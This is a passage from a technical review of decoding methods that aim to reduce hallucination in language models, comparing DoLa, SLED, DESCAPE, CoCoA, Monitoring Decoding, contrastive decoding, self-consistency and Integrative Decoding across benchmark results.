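On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, DoLa raised the combined truth and informativeness score by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. Generation took only 1% to 8% longer.

Part of this improvement came from answering more often rather than more truthfully. The 33-billion-parameter model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions with ordinary decoding, but to only 8% with DoLa. Its informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, which raised the combined score even though its truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for instance, it declined to comment with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

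This objection applies less to FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the true continuation of a passage from four options and cannot decline to answer. DoLa's gains there were mostly between two and four points. Contrasting with later layers worked best on TruthfulQA, but earlier layers worked best on FACTOR, whose options are long sentences. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller and older model, DoLa cut accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the layers of such a small model do not differ enough in the factual knowledge they encode.

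### Retests on longer answers and newer models

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* compared both methods with ordinary decoding on biographies and on short answers to medical questions. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, fine-tuned on example responses. The table gives factual precision.

| Model and task | Ordinary decoding | ITI | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
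| Llama 1, biographies | 0.568 | 0.669 | 0.754 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.696 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 0.635 | 0.730 | 0.690 |

DoLa's large gain on Llama 1 biographies came from reducing wrong claims from 12.2 to 3.8 per biography, although correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 11.8. On Llama 2 biographies, both counts rose slightly and precision stayed flat. ITI was more consistent, and on Llama 2 it raised the number of correct claims from 12.2 to 18.5 while adding only about half a wrong claim. However, ITI had an advantage because its probes were trained on claims from the same tasks, labelled by FActScore, while DoLa received no such labels.

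The same paper tested DoLa on Llama-2-Chat, Meta's conversational version of the model. Precision rose from 0.748 to 0.802 on biographies but fell from 0.636 to 0.582 on medical questions. When the researchers added DoLa to models they had already trained for factuality, precision rose in three of four cases but fell from 0.895 to 0.865 on Llama 2 biographies.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, found that DoLa had almost no effect on six instruction-tuned models from different developers. On the test about computer scientists' achievements, DoLa changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.5 points, and on LongFact it changed F1@128 by less than one point. They set DoLa to contrast with later layers in every test, although Chuang and colleagues had found earlier layers better for long sentences, which may have hidden some benefit on the longer texts. This choice cannot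 explain the result on TruthfulQA, because later layers had worked best there and truthfulness still changed by no more than 1.2 points.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest retest of DoLa. They tested ten models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and FACTOR's news passages, and searched for the best settings for each model. Llama 1 improved clearly, with MC1 rising from 0.26 to 0.32. Pythia, an older research model, improved on TruthfulQA but fell from 51% to 48% on FACTOR. The other eight models gained almost nothing or got worse. For the largest, Qwen 2 72B, MC1 fell from 0.44 to 0.39 and MC2 from 0.63 to 0.46.

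Da Silva and colleagues also found that part of the original improvement came from the scoring. Chuang and colleagues had omitted the final softmax when computing the multiple-choice scores, as they disclosed in an appendix. Without it, the scores are not probabilities, and summing them over an answer's tokens can favour or penalise long answers. DoLa raises LLaMA-7B's MC2 score from 0.41 to 0.64 without the softmax but only to 0.52 with it, a gain about half as large but still substantial.

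### SLED, a successor to DoLa

*SLED* (self logits evolution decoding, 2024) also reads predictions from earlier layers, but it uses all of them instead of choosing one. Rashtchian and Juan explain in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (2025) that it adjusts the final logits using a weighted average of the layers' predictions. In one of their examples, a shopper buys six toys at 10 tokens each and gets a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the last layer favours an equals sign, which leads to the wrong total of 60. Many of the intermediate layers favour another multiplication sign, which leads to 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54. Here the earlier layers make the better prediction, the reverse of the Olympia example.

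Rashtchian and Juan of Google Research report that SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets. The models included Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both open models. The researchers list long-form writing as future work, so these results do not show whether SLED helps with biographies.

SLED also takes some effort to apply to new models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports having to update the method for recent models and contacting the SLED team to reproduce it accurately. It then searched for the best settings for each model on a set of school mathematics problems.

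In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa and SLED on three instruction-tuned models as comparisons for their own method, DESCAPE, which penalises words that look fabricated. In the table below, the TruthfulQA column shows the combined truth and informativeness score, and the TriviaQA column shows F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the listed one.

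| Model | Decoding | FActScore | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 47.1 | 44.4 | 54.6 |
| | DoLa | 47.3 | 39.3 | 49.4 |
| | SLED | 49.3 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 47.0 | 41.6 | 54.4 |
| | DoLa | 45.6 | 43.0 | 51.8 |
| | SLED | 45.0 | 43.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 40.7 | 39.7 | 56.0 |
| | DoLa | 28.6 | 34.3 | 45.8 |
| | SLED | 39.1 | 41.7 | 52.6 |

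DoLa lowered seven of the nine scores, and its worst result was a 12-point drop in Qwen2.5's FActScore. SLED was less harmful, raising four scores and lowering five, but no gain exceeded 2.2 points. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent facts, both methods roughly halved Llama-3.1's score under strict grading, from 30.0 to 16.8 with DoLa and 15.7 with SLED. Comparison methods may get less tuning than a paper's own method, so these figures could understate what DoLa and SLED can do. However, Cheng and colleagues and Da Silva and colleagues also found that DoLa had little benefit on recent models.

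### Why the gains may not transfer

The best-supported conclusion is that DoLa's effect depends on the model family. Da Silva and colleagues used the same questions and scoring for every model, and only Llama 1 and, in part, Pythia benefited. Chuang and colleagues had also reported a large gain on MPT-7B, another model from 2023, whose combined TruthfulQA score rose from 26.6% to 46.0%. DoLa's gains are therefore not limited to LLaMA, but the models that clearly benefited are all old.

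Measurements in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suggest why. *PruneCD* (2025) found that the early-layer predictions DoLa uses in this model have an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the maximum possible entropy is about 11.76 nats. The early layer therefore gives all tokens nearly the same probability, and subtracting its log-probabilities leaves their ranking almost unchanged. DoLa makes this problem more likely by selecting the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, since a nearly uniform distribution is very far from a confident one. *PruneCD* instead gets the weaker prediction by running the model with some layers removed, which keeps more information about which tokens are plausible.

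Da Silva and colleagues found a related pattern when they traced the probabilities of right and wrong TruthfulQA answers through the layers of several models. Both kinds of answer stayed improbable for most of the network and then rose at the same layer. This contradicts the assumption behind the Olympia example, that the true answer rises later than the merely plausible one. If two candidates start from about the same tiny probability, dividing by that probability cannot change which one ranks higher.

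These measurements explain why DoLa might do nothing, but not why it made Qwen2.5 so much worse. One possible cause is the repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues added because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences. The penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, and it lowered scores on two reasoning tests when added to ordinary decoding. A biography has to repeat names and dates, so the penalty could introduce errors. Running DoLa on the same biographies with and without the penalty would test this guess.

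Instruction tuning is a less convincing explanation. Llama-2-Chat gained 5.4 points from DoLa on the biographies in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, but lost 0.6 points on the achievements test used by Cheng and colleagues. Both papers used the 7-billion-parameter chat model, so the difference must come from the task, the settings or chance. Instruction tuning did not weaken ITI in Li and colleagues' experiments either. With directions learned from half of the questions, ITI added about 33 points for the instruction-tuned Alpaca and 12 for the original LLaMA-7B.

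Poor settings probably do not explain the multiple-choice results. Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of layers for each model and then six thresholds for the plausibility filter, and neither made much difference. They did not run this search on long answers, where the choice of layers could matter more.

It is still unclear what changed in the newer models. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of pretraining that many developers now add, in which the model learns from higher-quality text in smaller steps. They tested this on OLMo, an open model with published copies from different points in training. The answers rose late in the network both before and after the second stage, and the pattern had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, very early in training. This is evidence against the second stage being the cause, at least in OLMo. They also compared features such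 as the number of layers and vocabulary size, but found no pattern that would predict how a model responds to steering. They speculate that the amount and quality of the training text play a part, but testing this would require controlled training runs.

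## Penalising words that look fabricated: DESCAPE and related decoders

ITI and DoLa intervene at every token, whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. Several newer decoders instead estimate the risk that each possible continuation is fabricated and penalise the risky ones. If one false word tends to lead to others, preventing the first could also prevent some of the later ones.

### How one false word leads to others

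Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered no, giving 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and the product is 9,685. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. It had made a false claim that it could identify as false, apparently because the claim fitted the answer it had already given.

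The researchers repeated this with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before giving any reasoning, and got most of the questions wrong. When the researchers later presented the false supporting claims on their own, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers, but the reasoning behind the remaining ones usually contained snowballed errors too.

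These questions require the model to justify its first word, which a biography seldom does. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study. They then put an error into each first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue from there. The precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the precision of everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that long biographies become less accurate mainly because the model uses up the facts it can state reliably.

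*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the link between neighbouring errors in long answers from the open Qwen3 models. In the smallest model's answers, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely, although that model made fewer errors overall. About 29% of the larger model's claims were false after a true claim, which implies about 50% after a false one.

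This correlation does not prove that the first error caused the second. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure part of a subject, so the model may lack information about both. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence about causes, but it used errors that little else depends on. A wrong birth date hardly affects the rest of a biography, whereas a wrong profession could lead the model to invent an employer and prizes. Snowballing therefore probably matters most when later claims have to fit the false one, and in other cases a decoder has to catch each error separately.

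### How DESCAPE finds its signal

Ryu and colleagues designed DESCAPE (September 2026) to stop snowballing at the first false word. It takes its signal from the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), small networks that sit alongside the attention heads in each layer and process each token's activations separately. Earlier experiments traced much of a model's factual recall to the MLPs in its middle layers.

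To find the layers that matter most, the researchers took TriviaQA questions that the model could already answer. They set the MLP outputs to zero in seven neighbouring layers at a time, starting with layers 8 to 14 and moving up four layers at each step. For each window of layers, they measured how far the log-probability of the model's correct answer fell. The largest drop came from layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and from layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B, though in Qwen2.5 the effect was spread more evenly across windows. Switching off attention heads instead had a much smaller effect.

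With the window fixed, the same comparison gives a signal for any candidate token $v$:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the token's usual probability and $p_{\text{off}}(v)$ is its probability with the window switched off. If switching off the window cuts a name's probability from 0.40 to 0.02, the signal is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If it cuts the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.45, the signal is about 0.1. In correct answers, the signal was high for names, numbers and other factual tokens and close to zero for function words.

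Computing the signal directly requires running the model twice for every token. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the window and the candidate token. They recorded the true signal while the model answered up to 3,000 general questions, and gave large values extra weight in training so that the probe would not miss spikes. The probe is trained only to predict how much a token depends on the window, whereas the probes in ITI are trained on labels for true and false statements.

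### Scoring the next word

DESCAPE adjusts each candidate's log-probability using the predicted signal $\hat\delta(v)$:

$$S(v) = \log p(v) - \alpha \max(0,\ \hat\delta(v) - \tau) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\tau_f \le \hat\delta(v) < \tau]$$

The last term adds a bonus of $\gamma$ when the signal lies between the two thresholds. In the main experiments $\tau_f = 0.5$, $\tau = 3$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. A token with a signal below 0.5 keeps its usual score. Between 0.5 and 3, the bonus in effect multiplies the token's probability by 1.35. Above 3, a penalty replaces the bonus and grows with the signal. At a signal of 5, it in effect divides the probability by 2.7.

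The decoder combines these scores with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends each one. DESCAPE keeps five partial texts, considers 12 next tokens for each, and finally chooses the text with the best total score after adjusting for length.

Ryu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about which country in Northern Europe has had the best scores since 2015 on PISA, an international test of school pupils. The reference answer is Estonia. With ordinary decoding, Llama-3.1 named Finland, and with DESCAPE it named Estonia. These invented numbers show how the scores could produce that change:

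| Candidate | Probability | Signal | Log-probability | Adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.50 | 5.0 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.69 |
| Estonia | 0.30 | 2.0 | −1.20 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

### Large gains on one model

The table compares DESCAPE with ordinary decoding and with plain beam search, which also uses five partial texts. The TruthfulQA column gives the combined truth and informativeness score, FreshQA uses strict grading, and the last two columns show exact match.

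| Model | Decoding | FActScore | TruthfulQA | FreshQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 47.1 | 44.4 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 35.7 |
| | Beam search | 44.9 | 44.9 | 28.8 | 7.7 | 53.6 |
| | DESCAPE | 67.2 | 48.5 | 29.2 | 1.8 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 47.0 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| | Beam search | 48.2 | 42.6 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 41.2 |
| | DESCAPE | 47.9 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 41.2 |
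| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 40.7 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 48.1 |
| | Beam search | 41.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 48.4 |
| | DESCAPE | 40.8 | 42.2 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 49.6 |

The 20-point gain on Llama-3.1 biographies is by far the largest effect. On the other two models, FActScore rose by less than a point, and plain beam search did slightly better than DESCAPE. TruthfulQA scores improved on all three models, but for Llama-3.1 the improvement came entirely from more informative answers, as truthfulness fell slightly from 62.9% to 62.0%.

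Even on Llama-3.1, the signal may explain only a small part of the gain in FActScore. In a pilot with 100 biographies, Ryu and colleagues set both the penalty and the bonus to zero, and their decoder scored 57.8, against 61.6 for the full method. The signal added about four points, but even without it the decoder scored well above the 47.1 in the main table. Either the 100 people were easier to write about or some other part of the decoder helps. Running the zero-penalty version on the full set of biographies would show which.

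Exact match on Natural Questions fell sharply for Llama-3.1, mainly because its answers grew from about 12 tokens to 44. By the looser measure, which accepts any response containing a listed answer, Llama-3.1 improved from 41.9% to 49.6% on Natural Questions and stayed at about 75% on TriviaQA. (The paper's table has the two datasets the other way round, but this must be a mistake, because several exact-match scores would then be higher than the looser ones.) A longer answer has more chances to contain the right string, so this measure probably overstates DESCAPE's benefit. At steps where the model already ranked the correct token first, DESCAPE kept it first at least 97.9% of the time, so it rarely overturned a right choice on these short questions.

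DESCAPE replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It gave wrong answers to about 15% of the questions that plain beam search answered correctly, but it corrected enough other answers to raise the overall score by one point.

DESCAPE took 1.10 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, while plain beam search took 1.54 times as long. DESCAPE stops searching once a finished text outscores all the unfinished ones. Without that rule, it took about twice as long per token. DESCAPE's answers can also be longer. A Natural Questions answer from Llama-3.1, at 44 tokens instead of 12, would take about four times as long as with ordinary decoding.

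### Why would the signal spike for false facts?

The signal measures how much a word depends on the middle-layer MLPs. If those MLPs retrieve facts, a high value should indicate that the model has retrieved something, whether or not it is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that internal signals in general reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. The paper distinguishes hallucinations that arise from the same recall process as correct answers from those detached from the input. It finds that the first kind are much harder to detect. They are also more common for popular topics. Finland is a plausible example, since its schools are famous for their PISA results, and a model could retrieve that association as readily as a fact.

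This explains why the signal would be high for "Finland", but DESCAPE works only if it is higher than the signal for "Estonia". If the two signals in the example were swapped, the formula would penalise the right answer and reward the wrong one. One possible but untested reason for a difference is that many parts of the network support a well-known fact, so its probability stays high when one window is off, while a false association may depend on that window alone.

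The evidence that the signal spikes on hallucinated words is also weaker than it looks. Ryu and colleagues compared the hallucinated words in wrong TruthfulQA answers with all the other words in those answers. Many of the other words are function words, whose signal is always near zero, so the comparison could show a difference even if true names and dates spiked as often as false ones. A better test would compare false names with true names.

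Other results in the paper suggest that the exact signal matters less than the theory implies. Replacing the probe's estimate with the true signal slightly worsened the TruthfulQA score on all three models. The researchers also tried setting the thresholds automatically from the range of signals each model produces. For Llama-3.1, this moved the bonus band to 3.1–7.4, so the decoder rewarded tokens that the main version penalises, but the TruthfulQA score changed by only half a point.

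In the pilot, the penalty alone raised the TruthfulQA score from 43.6 to 51.6 and FActScore from 57.8 to 60.7. But two runs of the full method with identical settings scored 52.8 and 48.2 on TruthfulQA, so the pilot is too small to measure the benefit precisely. It also cannot show whether the penalty works by detecting falsehoods or by making the model avoid certain words, whether or not they are correct.

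### Disagreement between middle layers

CoCoA ("confusion and consistency aware" decoding) also uses the middle layers but doesn't need a probe. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, assume that a model's activations stay fairly stable from one middle layer to the next when it recalls a fact successfully, and change more when recall fails.

The decoder intervenes only where several next tokens have similar probabilities. There it writes a short continuation from each one. For every continuation $S$, it averages the activations over the tokens at each layer in the middle third of the network and measures how much their direction changes between neighbouring layers. The average change is the disagreement $D(S)$. In the main version, the decoder then chooses the continuation with the highest value of

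$$\log p(S)\,[1 + \alpha D(S)]$$

Because $\log p(S)$ is negative, disagreement lowers the score, and lowers it more for less probable continuations. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and two continuations have log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3, with disagreements of 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are −2.60 and −2.53, so the less probable but more stable continuation scores higher.

On TruthfulQA, CoCoA raised the combined score from 37.8% to 50.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.9% to 53.4% for Mistral-7B. On three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the same version lowered the score by 0.2 to 2.5 points. A variant that compares each middle layer with the final one raised the score by 2.2 points on the smallest Qwen model but lowered it on the two larger ones. CoCoA took about 1.3 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

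Here too, part of the improvement does not depend on the signal. With $\alpha$ set to zero, the decoder still compares whole continuations but ignores disagreement. This alone raised Llama-3.1's truthfulness from 66.0% to 76.3%, and adding the disagreement penalty raised it only to 80.0%. The penalty raised informativeness more, from 55.4% to 62.8%. With CoCoA, Llama-3.1 also replied "I have no comment" to 22% of the questions, up from 13.5%, but the penalty did not cause this increase, since the rate was 23% without it. On the questions it did answer, the combined score rose from 40.0% to 60.8%, and about nine points of that gain came from the penalty. This is stronger evidence that the signal is useful than DESCAPE's results on biographies, but it comes from only one model and one kind of question.

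Like DESCAPE, CoCoA has difficulty with confident errors. If one wrong token has nearly all the probability, the decoder has no close alternatives to compare, so it does not intervene.

### Bringing in a second model

An outside model can help in such cases because it may not share the error. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, argue that voting across samples cannot correct such errors. Their decoder has a larger model from the same family check the text a few tokens at a time. It gives each block of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the score

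$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

where $p$ is the probability from the model writing the text and $p^*$ the probability from the larger one. The weights $w_s$ give earlier tokens more influence. If the smaller model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the larger one gives it 0.1, the ratio is only 0.11, while it is 1 where the two agree. When a block's score is too low, the decoder rewrites it with a small tree search. It tries two tokens at each step for every partial text, and keeps the three versions that the larger model favours most relative to the smaller one.

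Chang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with checkers of 70 or 27 billion parameters. The share of responses containing a listed answer rose by 7 to 11 points on TriviaQA and by 4 to 8 points on Natural Questions. The combined TruthfulQA score rose by 4 to 7 points. These gains are more consistent than those of DESCAPE or CoCoA, but the method is not reference-free, because the larger model acts as an outside source of facts. The method took 5.7 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, compared with 9 to 16 times for methods that sampled eight full answers. The main comparison also omits letting the larger model answer the question itself, an obvious alternative for anyone who can run that model as a checker.

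Chakrabarti's work on snowballing gives another reason to look outside the model. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, so the model's own signals weakened just as errors became more likely. He then ran a stronger model alongside the one generating the text. Where their predictions differed sharply, he made the generating model less likely to choose tokens for which the gap between the two was unusually large or small. False claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Intervening only between a false claim and the next one still prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. Chakrabarti treats this as an upper limit on what a decoder could achieve without the stronger model.

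Regularized Contrastive Decoding uses a second model that is worse than the first. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on thousands of hallucinated responses so that it would favour false answers. During this training they also shifted the numerical representations of the input words slightly, in whichever direction made the task hardest. The aim was to teach the model subtle errors as well as obvious ones. If $p_h$ is the probability from this hallucinating model, the decoder scores each token by

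$$F(v) = \log p(v) - \lambda \log p_h(v)$$

The method applies the same kind of plausibility filter as DoLa, so that the subtraction cannot promote nonsense. One test question asks when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The correct answer is 1995 and a common false one is 1986, so the choice depends on the third digit. The hallucinating model gives "8" more probability than the original model does and "9" less, so the subtraction favours 1995.

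On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, this raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score from 37.6% to 50.1%. Exact match rose from 46.5% to 51.2% on TriviaQA and from 23.5% to 26.6% on Natural Questions. Decoding took 2.8 times as long. Without the shifted inputs, the method still scored 46.3% on TruthfulQA and 50.9% on TriviaQA, so most of the benefit came from subtracting a hallucinating model.

Sheng and colleagues trained several hallucinating models on different kinds of data, such as dialogues and summaries, and reported the best result for each test, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect. Depending on the data, MC1 on TruthfulQA ranged from 43.1% to 50.1%, and accuracy on one part of FACTOR ranged from 66.1% to 78.8%. They also tested only Llama 2 models, including the 70-billion-parameter version, where the method raised MC1 from 37.7% to 54.7%. DoLa's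 gains on early Llama models mostly disappeared on other model families, and the gains from a subtraction tuned on Llama 2 could too.

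## Letting several sampled answers vote on each word: Integrative Decoding

A decoder can also draw on several complete answers from the same model, which takes neither a probe nor a second model. For short answers, a majority vote is enough. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method for reasoning problems. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer $m$ times, a program extracts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and the most frequent one wins:

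$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Voting helps when right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and divides the rest evenly among six wrong answers. A vote over 40 samples is nearly always right, even though a single sample is usually wrong. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the answer gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested confidence weighting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and it never significantly beat the plain vote.

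Counting votes works only if a program can tell which answers match. Two biographies of the same person almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote and none would win. Even if a program could match them, voting on whole biographies couldn't combine the right birth date from one with the right profession from another. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

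### Selecting and merging whole answers

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) left that judgement to the model. Their method, USC, puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. With eight samples, truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. A perfect selector would have reached 93.8% and 94.9% with the same samples, so the model had written at least one truthful answer to most questions, but USC often failed to choose it. USC also cannot remove a false statement from the answer it picks, or add a fact that only another answer contains.

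Choosing one sentence at a time partly solves this problem. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, sample five versions of the next sentence and keep the one whose words appear in the most samples. They then sample the following sentence as a continuation of the text chosen so far. If sentence $i$ has words $w_1, \dots, w_m$, its score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \#\{\text{samples containing } w_j\}$$

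Suppose nine words of a ten-word sentence appear in all five samples, and the tenth word is a year. If three samples have the right year, the sentence with that year scores 4.8. The same sentence with a wrong year found in only one sample scores 4.6. The wrong year lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so a difference in ordinary wording can affect the score more than the factual error does.

In tests with Llama 2, human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences generated with this method on one set of news summaries, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On another set, the two were almost equal, at 74.1% and 73.9%. Both tests measured whether a summary matched its article, so they do not show whether the method helps a model recall facts.

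Other methods build a new answer from what the samples share. In *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose fine-grained self-consistency (FSC), which shows the model all the samples and asks it to extract and combine the common parts. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) splits each answer into facts and checks every fact against the other answers. It then either selects the best-supported answer or writes a new one from well-supported facts. This method addresses the problem directly but takes a large number of model calls.

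### How Integrative Decoding chooses a word

Cheng and colleagues designed Integrative Decoding, or ID, to get the benefit of such checks without carrying them out. Like SelfCheckGPT, they treat a statement as more reliable when more of the sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the prompt $x$ support it. A good new answer $y$ should therefore contain well-supported statements and also read as a natural response to the prompt. Writing $\bar f(y, r_j)$ for the average support that sample $r_j$ gives to the statements in $y$, and $G(x,y)$ for the usual log-probability of the answer, they want to maximise

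$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\bar f(y, r_j) + \alpha\, G(x, y)\right]$$

Computing $\bar f$ directly would require a language model to compare every statement with every sample. ID avoids this by making $k$ copies of the prompt. Each copy contains the question, one sampled answer, and the question again with an instruction to answer it afresh. Cheng and colleagues assume that the log-probability of $y$ in copy $j$ is proportional to the expression in brackets. In other words, a model that has just seen an answer will favour text that agrees with it and still reads well. The search for the best complete answer would take too long, so the decoder chooses one token at a time:

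$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_v \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(v \mid x, r_j, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. Every copy receives the chosen token, so all of them continue from the same text and end with the same answer. ID adds sets of log-probabilities together, whereas DoLa subtracts one set from another.

In the paper's illustration, a model writes a biography of Harry Potter and has reached the words "Born on". Two of the sampled answers say July and one says May. (A fourth gives no month.) With invented probabilities, the three copies might predict:

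| Sampled answer in the copy | July | May |
|---|---|---|
| Born in July | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Born in May | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Born in July | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.112 | 0.007 |

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities, so July wins by a factor of 16. Unlike in a majority vote, a word needs some support from every copy, and one very confident copy can outweigh the rest. If the second copy gave July 0.005 and May 0.9, the products would be 0.0028 for July and 0.0090 for May, so May would win even though the other two copies strongly favour July. Averaging the probabilities would still pick July, by 0.50 to 0.37.

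### Does a copy favour the answer it contains?

The assumption cannot be exactly true, because a log-probability is never above zero, while the expression in brackets is close to 1 for an answer that is fully supported and almost certain. ID needs only the weaker condition that each copy tends to rank text that agrees with its sampled answer above text that does not.

Cheng and colleagues tested this tendency by measuring how well eight samples supported the final answer. GPT-4 compared each statement in the answer with each sample, scoring 1 if the sample supported the statement, 0 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. Ordinary sampled answers averaged between 0.60 and 0.71, depending on the model. ID raised the average by 0.04 to 0.09 and scored higher than every rival method on all six models. GPT-4 also judged most of ID's answers to be as fluent as those from ordinary decoding,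 and on four of the six models it preferred ID's fluency more often than that of ordinary decoding.

These results support the weaker condition, but they do not show that agreement alone made the answers more accurate. In the biography test, the prompt in each copy also includes a warning that the earlier answer may contain mistakes and an instruction to extract the correct information. Some of the gain could come from this prompt. Self-reflection, a rival method, uses a similar warning but puts all the samples in one prompt, with no vote on each word. It raised biography accuracy by 7.4 points on Llama 3, about half of ID's gain, but by only 1.7 points on Gemma 2, compared with 15.2 for ID. The prompt may therefore explain much of ID's improvement on Llama 3, but probably little of its improvement on Gemma 2.

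### Results on six model families

The main experiment used instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The biography test covered 128 computer scientists, and GPT-4 checked the five achievements listed for each against Wikipedia. For this test and TruthfulQA, Cheng and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the number of samples, from one to 16. On LongFact they used 16. The table compares greedy decoding with ID. The TruthfulQA column gives the combined truth and informativeness score, and LongFact recall uses a target of 128 facts.

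| Model | TruthfulQA | Biography accuracy | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 → 55.3 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 88.1 → 89.0 | 75.6 → 77.5 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 → 62.8 | 26.6 → 42.0 | 90.0 → 92.2 | 70.7 → 77.7 |
| Mistral | 74.7 → 78.4 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 61.1 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2 | 54.7 → 59.4 | 29.1 → 35.5 | 90.0 → 91.7 | 57.1 → 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 67.1 → 76.3 | 37.2 → 52.4 | 95.7 → 97.1 | 58.3 → 69.7 |
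| GLM-4 | 57.2 → 64.5 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 87.2 → 89.2 | 62.7 → 66.4 |

Integrative Decoding raised every score, which none of the rival methods did, but the size of the gain varied greatly. Llama 3 went from 1.3 to 2.0 correct achievements per scientist, while Llama 2 stayed below one. Even in the best result, from Gemma 2, nearly half of the achievements were wrong.

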